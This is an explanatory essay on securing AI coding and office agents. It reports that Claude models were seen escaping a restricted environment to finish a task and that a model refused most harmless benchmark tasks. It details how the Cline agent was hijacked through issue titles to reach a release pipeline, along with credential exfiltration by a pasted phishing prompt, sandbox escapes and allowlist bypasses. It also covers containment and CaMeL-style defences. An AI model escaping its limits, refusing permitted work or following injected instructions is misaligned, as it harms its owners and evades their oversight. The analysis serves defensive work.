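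At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists only one change, an added step that installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline's own program was identical to that in the previous release. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

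*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that programmers and automated systems downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the tool for the 30 days ending on 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Cline's usual traffic delivered the release, so the intruder did not have to attract anyone. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

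Security companies disagreed about the harm. Likhith considered a secretly installed copy of OpenClaw dangerous because it has broad access to a computer and can run a background service that survives a restart. Plate pointed out that the tampered release did not install or start that service, judged the impact low and told users they did not need to replace their passwords and keys. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) advised users to replace any passwords and keys that were on an affected machine. Plate's judgement fits the one known change to the package, but the intruder could have used the same token to install something much worse.

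### What Khan tested and what the intruder did

Khan carried out only the first step of the attack. He made his own copy of Cline's repository (the project's store of code) and ran the agent there with his own Anthropic key. In every attempt, Claude ran the code that his hostile issue titles pointed to, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his later statement that he did not conduct overt testing on Cline's repository. He worked out the later steps from Cline's public configuration files and his experience with the same technique on other projects.

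Someone other than Khan tried the attack on Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account named "glthub-actions", spelled with a lower-case L to imitate the name of GitHub's automation service, filed the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title copied the ones Khan had tried in his public test repository. Snyk dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is correct for the tampered release but not for the hostile issue.

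| Step | What Khan established | Evidence about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the agent with an issue title | He reproduced it on his copy | Bargury recovered the hostile issue of 28 January |
| Tamper with files that the release job uses | He inferred it from Cline's configuration | Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February |
| Copy the publishing tokens | He inferred it from Cline's configuration | An anonymous e-mail to Khan on 10 February claimed to have working tokens |
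| Publish a tampered release | He inferred it from how the registries handle tokens | Version 2.3.0 appeared on 17 February |

The evidence for the issue and the tampered release is strong, but the evidence that the same intruder was behind both is circumstantial. Khan thought the issue agent was the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm that the intruder had used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but his evidence ties the account only to the issue. A draft in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the record of Bargury's investigation, left open whether a third person had obtained the token and published the release.

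Bargury thinks the intruder was hunting for bugs and meant the release as a demonstration. The software the release installed was legitimate, and a day before the hostile issue the same account had attacked a test repository that New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Cline audited everything published on its three distribution channels between 21 December and 9 February and found no other unauthorised release.

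### Reach as a search through a graph

According to Cline's post-mortem, the automated job that ran the agent could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change the code. Willison noted that the job also had no access to the secrets used for publishing. Someone who planned from these permissions alone might have expected a hijacked agent to do little more than post offensive replies.

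The worst-case assumption counts an agent's whole reach, which an engineer can work out by drawing a graph. Each node is a kind of access, and an arrow from X to Y means that anyone who has X can get Y. Cline's chain needs five nodes:

- **I: write an issue.** Anyone with a GitHub account could do this.
- **T: run commands in the triage job.** The arrow I → T existed because the agent read the titles of issues and had a shell.
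- **C: change the shared cache.** A cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs need not download them again. T → C existed because any job on a repository's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if the job has no use for it.
- **N: run commands in the nightly release job.** Cline published a test version every night, and the job that did so took program files from the cache and ran them. That made the arrow C → N.
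- **P: publish Cline to its users.** The nightly job had tokens for npm and for two stores of editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. N → P existed because the same tokens also worked for the main releases.

The tokens worked for both nightly and main releases because of how the registries issue them. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published both versions of its extension under one identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both.

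To compute reach, start with the access a person already has and add everything that an arrow leads to. Repeat this until a round adds nothing new. For someone who can write an issue, the rounds are:

R₀ = {I}
R₁ = {I, T}
R₂ = {I, T, C}
R₃ = {I, T, C, N}
R₄ = {I, T, C, N, P}

A fifth round adds nothing, so R₄ is the full reach. A search that starts from the agent's own access gives {T, C, N, P}. That set includes publishing, although nobody gave the agent permission to publish.

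The search also shows why one of Cline's safeguards did not help. Cline told Khan that its maintainers had to approve production releases, but the nightly job's tokens offered another route to P that bypassed this approval. An engineer who checks every arrow into P would find both routes.

However, a search can follow only the arrows that somebody has drawn. A real project has far more than five nodes, and two jobs that share a cache may look unconnected. In Cline's case, the missing arrow was the shared cache, and that risk was already public. After an attack in late 2024, the security company Socket repeated a rule from Khan's earlier research that nobody should run untrusted code on the main branch if any other job there uses GitHub's cache. An agent that runs commands while reading strangers' text breaks that rule even if all the code in the repository is trustworthy.

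### Cutting one arrow

The five nodes form a single path, so removing any one arrow would have stopped someone who could only write an issue from publishing Cline's main releases. What the attacker could still do depends on which arrow is removed.

| Arrow | How to cut it | What the attacker would still have |
|---|---|---|
| I → T | Take away the agent's shell and its tools for changing files | Some influence over how the agent sorts and answers issues |
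| T → C | Run the triage job somewhere with a separate cache | Commands in the triage job, and the Anthropic key stored there |
| C → N | Have the release job download its files afresh | The same, plus a cache that other jobs may use |
| N → P | Publish nightly versions under a separate identity and package name | The nightly version and everyone who installs it |

Khan recommended all of these except the separate cache for triage. If Cline had made only one change, removing the shell would have brought the most benefit with the least downside. Sorting issues requires reading them, looking at some code and calling a few GitHub functions, and Khan proposed limiting the agent to those actions. This is the principle of least privilege, and Progent and MiniScope are attempts to write such limits for each task.

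Khan estimates that cutting C → N adds a few minutes of build time. It also protects the release job from anything else that can write to the cache, which might include a compromised software library. On 9 February Cline cut both arrows by removing the agent and no longer using the cache in jobs that publish.

By then it was probably too late for either to help, because whoever had copied the npm token no longer needed the path. A stolen credential gives its holder a direct arrow to P, which only revoking the credential removes. Cline's mistake with the npm token left that arrow in place for eight more days.

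Turning off publishing with long-lived tokens might have made the stolen token useless. Many registries now offer an alternative called trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from a specified build job and gives that job a short-lived credential. Plate inferred from the package's public records that Cline had turned this on for npm but still allowed publishing with the older, long-lived tokens. The two methods leave different traces. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged version 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after it appeared, partly because it came from a user account instead of the usual build job.

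### A fixed script in the agent's place

One could object that this was an ordinary flaw in a build pipeline, the chain of automated jobs that turns source code into a release, and that the AI agent was incidental. Khan himself writes that none of the components was new. The best evidence for the objection is a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for image recognition. The attackers got in through the name of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code). Snyk found that an ordinary automated job had run the name as a command. PyPI, the registry that distributed the library, reports in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attackers then tampered with the build cache. They later published a second round of malicious releases with an old token that nobody had revoked.

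The Cline attack followed almost the same steps as the Ultralytics attack, but exploited an agent instead of a faulty script. Ultralytics used trusted publishing, and the first malicious releases went out through it because the attackers had corrupted the build from which the registry accepted releases. Trusted publishing would therefore have protected Cline from a stolen token but not from an intruder who published from inside the nightly job.

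An attacker compromised Nx, a tool for building software, in a similar way in August 2025. A script that checked the titles of proposed code changes ran commands that the attacker had put in a title. The attacker then stole the project's npm token and published infected packages.

A fixed script in place of Cline's agent could thus have been just as dangerous, but only if its programmer had let it paste the issue's text directly into shell code. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, gives some idea of how often attempts to exploit this mistake fail. The security company Radware found at least 83 hostile posts in 61 public repositories, most of them from a 43-minute period on 1 September 2026. The commands in the posts could run only where a job contained this mistake, and Radware found evidence that they had run in two cases.

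If Cline had used a correct script that labelled issues by looking for words such as "crash" in their titles, a hostile title could have led to the wrong label. But the arrow I → T would not have existed, so the attacker could not have used an issue to reach the cache, even though the weakness in the pipeline would still have been there. A programmer can fix a script that runs titles as commands much as engineers fix SQL injection, but Cline's maintainers had no equivalent fix for an agent that reads titles and has a shell.

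The agent therefore gave the attacker a way in, and the pipeline provided the rest of the route. At Ultralytics and Nx, an attacker had to find a bug in a script, while at Cline the agent worked as its maintainers had configured it, and the attacker only had to write a persuasive sentence in English. Bargury found that the glthub-actions account used a script flaw against New Relic one day and an agent against Cline the next, which suggests that intruders care little about which of the two they use.

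An agent is safer than a faulty script in one respect, because the script runs the hostile command every time and a model may refuse. Khan's tests used a model from November 2025, and a newer one might refuse the same titles. But an attacker can try again, and Bargury found that glthub-actions opened and closed several more test issues on Cline's repository over the following three days.

The objection is still right about the fix. Separating the release job from the cache would have blocked this route whether the attacker got in through an agent or a faulty script, and engineers knew how to do it before Cline had an agent. A team that removes its agent without fixing the pipeline could still be attacked through a badly written script.

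### Later cases at GitHub and OpenAI

Researchers have since manipulated other agents that respond to public issues. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw that the security company Noma found in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature for running AI agents on a project's repositories. An outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get the agent to disclose data from its private ones. This worked because the agent had permission to read across repositories, and the result was a leak rather than a tampered release.

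A closer match to Cline came in November 2026. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) started from an agent that labels issues for OpenAI's coding tool Codex and gained control over the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm, where developers download it millions of times a month. The researchers escaped the isolated environment the agent ran in, so an engineer who draws the graph should also include an arrow out of that environment.

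Both cases were demonstrations, and Worty and Madder published theirs with OpenAI's permission. The cases show that Cline's configuration was not a one-off error by a small company, but they do not show how often criminals use this route. Worty and Madder work for Depi, whose software maps possible attack paths through popular code packages. The software had flagged the path into Codex before they tested it, but customers who saw the warning told Depi it must be a false alarm.

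## Anthropic's limits on what Claude can reach

Cline's issue agent could reach much more than its maintainers intended. In May 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models the agent used, explained how it tries to limit what Claude can reach in its own products. *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Anthropic claims that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the potential damage keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access. By May 2026 Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

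Even if both claims are right, the expected loss could rise. If the chance that an attempt steers the agent fell to a tenth of what it was while the damage within reach grew a hundredfold, the expected loss would be ten times as large. Anthropic does not estimate the damage, but it does report how often attacks succeed against one model. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. Because these figures cover only one model, they don't show how much the rate has fallen.

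In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from release because it judged that the model could do too much damage. For products it does release, Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent can do. Asking users to approve each action worked poorly because they approved about 93% of requests. Containment also limits harm that no attacker caused. For example, Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a restricted environment to help them finish a task.

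### A container, a sandbox and a virtual machine

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program to the files, network connections and other resources that someone has allowed. A container, one way to build a sandbox, gives a program its own set of files but usually shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, with its own kernel, and runs on a real computer called the host. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code.

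Anthropic uses a different design to limit what Claude can reach in each of three products. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also run code, for instance to build a spreadsheet. Claude Code is a coding agent that works on a programmer's own computer. Cowork does office work such as sorting files and writing reports. The table shows the designs as Anthropic described them in May 2026, with details from its product documentation.

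| | Claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The programmer's computer, inside limits that the operating system enforces | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What it can read | Files and data that the user supplies or connects | Nearly the whole computer, by default | A folder the user chooses, and Claude's settings folder |
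| What it can write | Temporary files in the container | The project folder and a temporary folder | The chosen folder, unless the user makes it read-only |
| What it can contact | Approved sources of software packages, or nothing, depending on the account | Sites that the user or an administrator approves | Addresses on a list |
| Where the user's credentials are | On the user's computer, out of reach | On the same computer, readable unless the user protects them | In the host's own password store, outside the virtual machine |
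| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own folders | Configuration, and some tools that do not work inside | A whole virtual machine has to start |

Egress controls limit what an agent can contact and are enforced outside the model. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* recommends that cautious organisations start with no network access in claude.ai's container, then allow package sources, and add other sites only as they need them. Without network access, Claude can still build a spreadsheet from files it already has, but it can't install missing software or fetch current data.

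Claude Code originally read files without asking, but asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox that let Claude run commands within fixed limits without asking about each one. Permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, though users may read requests more carefully when they see fewer of them.

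Anthropic documents the sandbox's gaps in detail. The sandbox is off by default, and it restricts only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Some software, including Docker, a common tool for running containers, does not work inside the sandbox, so programmers who need it have to make exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

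Anthropic reasoned that programmers can often judge whether a shell command is dangerous but most office workers cannot, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgement. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component had the authority to exempt it. Claude Code, by contrast, has a component that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox.

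Willison's (2026) *How we contain Claude across products* praised the detail in Anthropic's article of the same name. He had often complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them. But documentation cannot reveal a gap that its writers do not know about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that Cowork could get out of its virtual machine and read files across a Mac, including stored keys. They estimated that the flaw had exposed about 500,000 users. Anthropic closed their report without directly fixing the flaw.

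By then Cowork had begun to move off users' computers. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported on 7 July that tasks ran in the cloud by default, which avoids that escape from the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session on the company's servers. The agent can reach a user's local files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. But any local file it opens is processed on Anthropic's servers instead of staying on the device.

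### Credentials the agent can use but not read

An agent that can read a password or key may pass it to someone else, who can then use it without the agent. Anthropic had this problem in an early version of Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the code Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

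Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox because it decided that giving them fewer permissions was not enough. That would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and the guess would become less reliable as models improved. When the agent needs an outside service, it sends the request to a proxy, a program that fetches the credential from a separate store and makes the call for the agent. For Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, the system sets up access when it creates the sandbox, so the agent can download and upload code without handling the token.

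Claude Code can do something similar on a programmer's own computer. The programmer can have the sandbox give commands a meaningless placeholder instead of a key. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key, but only on requests to sites the programmer has approved for that key. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the programmer has to name each one.

Whoever had copied Cline's publishing token could still use it eight days after the maintainers removed the agent. If a proxy had held the token, someone who hijacked the agent could not have copied it and would have lost access when the agent's session ended.

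During the session, though, the hijacker could still have used the token through the agent. A proxy that adds the owner's key to every request for a site can itself be a confused deputy, because it lends the owner's authority to requests that someone else may have caused. The proxy therefore has to limit what it forwards to prevent misuse of the credential, since hiding it only prevents theft.

### The owner as a way in

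In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through the person using it. The researcher sent an employee an e-mail that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something and included a prompt to paste. The employee started Claude Code with the prompt, which mixed routine setup steps with instructions to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

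The runs measure how reliably one prompt worked after the employee had accepted it, not how many employees would fall for such an e-mail. Even so, the prompt worked in 96% of runs, compared with roughly 0.1% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. A low success rate on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about an attack that arrives by another route.

Anthropic's defences inside the model depend on what the user intends. They can treat an instruction in a web page as suspect because the user did not write it, but here the user entered the instruction. Anthropic compares Claude to a human contractor, who would have followed the same script. A checker that examines each action might still stop some attempts, because sending cloud credentials to an unknown address is suspicious no matter who asks. That would make a successful attack less likely, but an attacker could keep rewording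 the prompt.

Limits on file and network access apply no matter who gave the instruction. This attack would have failed if Claude had been unable to read the credentials or unable to contact the outside address. Anthropic advises using both limits. An agent with unrestricted network access can leak any file it can read, and one that can change any file may be able to alter the system and regain network access.

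Claude Code's sandbox would have provided these limits only with the right settings. By default, sandboxed commands can read credential files, and when a command tries to contact a new site, Claude Code usually asks the user. An employee already persuaded by the e-mail might well have agreed. An administrator can block access to those files and have the sandbox refuse unlisted sites without asking. To cover Claude's built-in file and web tools as well, the company would have to run all of Claude Code inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary.

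The worst-case assumption also covers anyone who can persuade the owner to paste text into a request, because the agent reads the owner's requests too. A developer who tries to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two by letting an agent read only its owner's messages has not fully removed untrustworthy inputs.

Anthropic's staff found another route to the company's agents while discussing the result. Someone had posted the working prompt in the internal Slack chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of the agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

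### Everything behind one approved address

In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that files could leave Cowork even though its egress control was working as designed (discussed in Willison, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, 14 January 2026). Cowork could contact only a short list of addresses, but the list had to include Anthropic's own for the product to work. A hostile file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was approved.

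According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor reported that the same weakness had been known in Claude Code since October 2025 and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Anthropic later added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the current session's token, so an upload to somebody else's account fails.

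Anthropic concluded that an entry on an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, is better understood as a grant of capability. It had thought of an entry as permission to talk to a place. In practice the entry permits every function that anyone can reach at that address, using any account whose credentials the agent can present:

grant from one address = functions at the address × accounts the agent can use

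The sign × here means every pairing of a function with an account.

A hypothetical coding agent has to fix one project on GitHub, and its allowlist contains only GitHub's address. Anthropic notes in the network documentation for another of its products that the GitHub addresses it uses to install packages also handle code downloads and uploads. The table covers four functions and two accounts, the owner's and one whose key an attacker has put in a file the agent reads.

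| Function | With the owner's account | With the attacker's account | A narrower grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download code | Reads any private project the owner can open | Brings in code the attacker has stored | This project, with the owner's account |
| Upload changes | Alters any project the owner can change | Sends private files to the attacker | This project, with the owner's account |
| Post a comment | Publishes private text in the owner's name | Publishes private text under another name | Refused |
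| Delete a branch | Destroys the owner's work | Does the owner no harm | Refused |

The single entry allows all eight pairings, but the task needs only two of them, each for one project. To enforce the narrower grant, a proxy has to check the function, the project and the account as well as the address. Even then, if the project is public, an attacker could make the agent upload a private file to it, then read it there themselves.

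Anthropic uses a proxy of this kind for Claude Code sessions in its own cloud. The proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine and allows GitHub API requests only for projects attached to the session. It blocks branch deletion but does not limit which branches the agent can change, so the owner has to protect important ones on GitHub itself. It also blocks one of GitHub's main APIs entirely, so some standard commands for handling issues and proposed changes fail.

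The sandbox on a programmer's own computer is less selective. By default, its proxy checks the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to be stolen.

A company that wants to grant narrower permissions has to write and maintain more of its own software, and Anthropic found that its defences tended to fail in such software. As of May 2026, its virtual machines and other standard components had held up, while its custom allowlist proxy had let files out. The Accomplish AI finding two months later weakens this contrast, because it relied partly on a flaw in Linux, a standard component.

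Limits can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code on a programmer's computer before the programmer agreed to trust the project. Claude Code was reading the project's settings as it started up, and Anthropic fixed this by making it wait for the user's consent.

### Blind spots, breakdowns and connectors

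Many companies install software on employees' computers that monitors for signs of an attack. This software could not inspect what Cowork did inside its virtual machine, because the boundary that confined Claude also blocked the monitoring. Anthropic offered activity logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but these are less useful than live monitoring when an attack takes minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, the interface through which companies retrieve records of their Claude use. Anthropic has since added Cowork's activity to the Compliance API, but companies' monitoring software still can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine or the cloud sandbox.

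So a security team has to choose between limiting an agent and watching it closely. The limit is worth more to a team that assumes the worst case, because monitoring can only detect a theft that the limit might have prevented. A company legally required to monitor its computers may not have that choice.

The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. When the whole agent ran inside it, any failure at start-up left the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop, which passes requests between the model and its tools, to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. Claude could then still answer and help the user find the fault if the virtual machine failed. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still gives instructions for Windows computers where the virtual machine's service is not running.

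Anthropic considers the effect of this change on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs. But in local sessions, the virtual machine no longer contains Claude's own file tools and web requests, which now depend on permission checks in the application.

Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as mail or document storage, extend Claude's reach the most. In claude.ai, a connector can still communicate after an administrator turns off the container's network access. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connector traffic passes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the list of allowed sites. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* tells users that isolation protects their computer but "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted".

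A Cowork user who connects a mailbox and lets Claude read and send mail therefore gives it much the same reach as the mail assistant described earlier, no matter how strong the sandbox around its code is. The user can reduce the risk by having Claude ask each time before it uses the sending tool.

The company behind a connector can also change what the connector does after the user has approved it. A programmer can read the code of a tool installed on their own computer and keep it at one version, but a tool that runs on someone else's server may behave differently the next day. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first.

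## CaMeL: permissions that depend on where data came from

Anthropic's sandboxes and proxies apply the same limits whatever text the agent has just read. An assistant that is allowed to send mail can do so whether its owner or a stranger suggested it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), makes each permission depend on where the data in a tool call came from. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL's capabilities are tags on data that record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's were references to files.

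### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern divides the agent's work between two language models. The planner receives the owner's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into named variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading their contents.

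A stranger's e-mail therefore cannot determine which actions the agent takes, but it can still corrupt the data those actions use. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with an example from the CaMeL paper. An owner asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up both and send the document. But if someone has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return an attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there.

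CaMeL's remedy is an interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the planner's decisions. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the planner writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it also runs that tool's policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call without involving either model.

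When a step in the program computes a value z from x and y, the tags combine:

sources of z = sources of x ∪ sources of y

readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

Everyone who contributed to x or y therefore counts as a source of z, and only people who may read both x and y may read z.

### Sending Bob his document

For the request about Bob, the planner might write a program like this one, with simplified names:

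```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's e-mail address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that the owner, Ann and Bob can open the notes, and that the owner and Bob can open the document. Just before the last line runs, the values have these tags:

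| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Notes file | Owner, Ann, Bob |
| name | Notes file | Owner, Ann, Bob |
| address | Notes file | Owner, Ann, Bob |
| document | Notes file, document store | Owner, Bob |

The notes file is a source of the document because the notes determined which file the program fetched. The document's readers are therefore {owner, Ann, Bob} ∩ {owner, Bob} = {owner, Bob}.

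In this example, the agent may send an e-mail only if every recipient is permitted to read the attachment. The interpreter identifies permitted readers by the e-mail addresses in the document store's sharing settings, which nobody can change by editing the notes. The table shows what happens with the original notes and with three altered versions.

| What the notes contain | Recipient | Attachment's permitted readers | Result |
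|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's address and the document he wanted | Bob | Owner, Bob | Sent |
| An attacker's address and the document Bob wanted | The attacker | Owner, Bob | Blocked |
| Bob's address and the name of a salary list | Bob | Owner, Ann | Blocked |
| Bob's address and the name of an old price list that he can open | Bob | Owner, Bob | Sent, although it is the wrong document |

The old price list gets through because the policy checks who may read a document, not whether it is the one Bob asked for.

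This policy would also block some legitimate emails, since people often send a file to someone who could not open it before. The system can ask the owner to approve the call instead of refusing it, as Willison describes for an unknown address. An engineer could also write a policy that accepts any address the owner typed into the request, because that address came only from the owner.

### What an outsider can still influence

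The worst-case assumption gives an outsider, P, the agent's whole reach. If the agent uses CaMeL, an engineer can narrow this for each request:

what P can cause = P's own authority ∪ calls in the program, with any values from P's text that the policies allow

This rule is still pessimistic, because it treats everything the quarantined model returns about P's text as if P had chosen it. But P cannot add a call to the program. If the owner of a mail assistant asks for a summary of new messages, the program needs no call that sends or deletes mail. Without one, a stranger can't cause either action, even though the assistant has permission for both. The rule from Bista and Willison would reduce the agent's privileges for as long as the stranger's text was in the input, whereas CaMeL restricts only the values that came from the stranger.

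In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show roughly how much of the protection comes from fixing the program in advance. They examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that a program for the task would never call, so it should fail even without policies. In the other 47, the program might contain a call that the attacker could misuse by changing a value, so the owner depends on the policies.

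One exception was a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs, the planner wrote a program that could call every tool and chose among them based on the file's contents, which gave the attacker access to all the tools again. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

The separation also depends on the owner having written the whole request. The planner treats everything in the request as trusted, so CaMeL would not have detected that an outsider wrote the phishing prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted into Claude Code. A policy might still have blocked the upload of the credentials.

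### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, a bank, travel booking and Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), there are now more than 900 pairs, and the injected text sits inside realistic material, such as the body of an e-mail. Fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether money moved or a message went out, so no language model has to judge the result.

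In the latest version of the CaMeL paper, from June 2025, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version, from March, reported 67%, and Debenedetti and colleagues then repeated the tests with newer models. CaMeL typically used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary tool-calling agent.

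Garby and colleagues report that AgentDojo counted two attacks on CaMeL as successful. In one, the owner had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to prevent this. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation matched the text the benchmark was checking for.

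Later tests by other researchers confirmed that CaMeL stops attacks but found that it solved far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on the whole benchmark through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested it with four recent models on the 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL solved 4 to 6 with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Garby and colleagues found that it solved 37.5% of the banking tasks with policies on and 67–71% with them off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

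The models and set-ups differed from those in the original paper, so these results do not show that the 77% was wrong, but they do show that the policies can cause many tasks to fail. On the Slack tasks, turning the policies on caused more failures than all other sources combined. Garby and colleagues quote the explanation in *Language-Based Agent Control* that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, an agent that pays incoming bills is useful because it sends money where an outsider's text tells it to.

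These scores may also overstate how much the protection reduces an agent's usefulness, because a benchmark counts a blocked call as a failure even though the owner could approve it in practice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers compare protected agents working without human help to undefended agents that, in real products, would stop and ask before most important actions.

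AgentDojo is also becoming a weak test of resistance to attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks in a version of the benchmark where several agents share each task. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. They warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. CaMeL's main advantage is that its limits don't depend on whether a model recognises an attack, and a benchmark of known attacks cannot measure that advantage well.

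### Five simpler designs

Many products do not need a planner that can write any program. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any harmful action. One of their six designs, "code-then-execute", is CaMeL's. The table lists the other five, with examples adapted from the paper.

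| Design | Example | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A customer-service chatbot sends a link to the customer's last order | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the customer's request |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An assistant e-mails today's calendar to the owner's boss | The content of the e-mail, but not its recipient |
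| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | An assistant finds this month's invoices for the accounts department | Whether the document that contains the text counts as an invoice |
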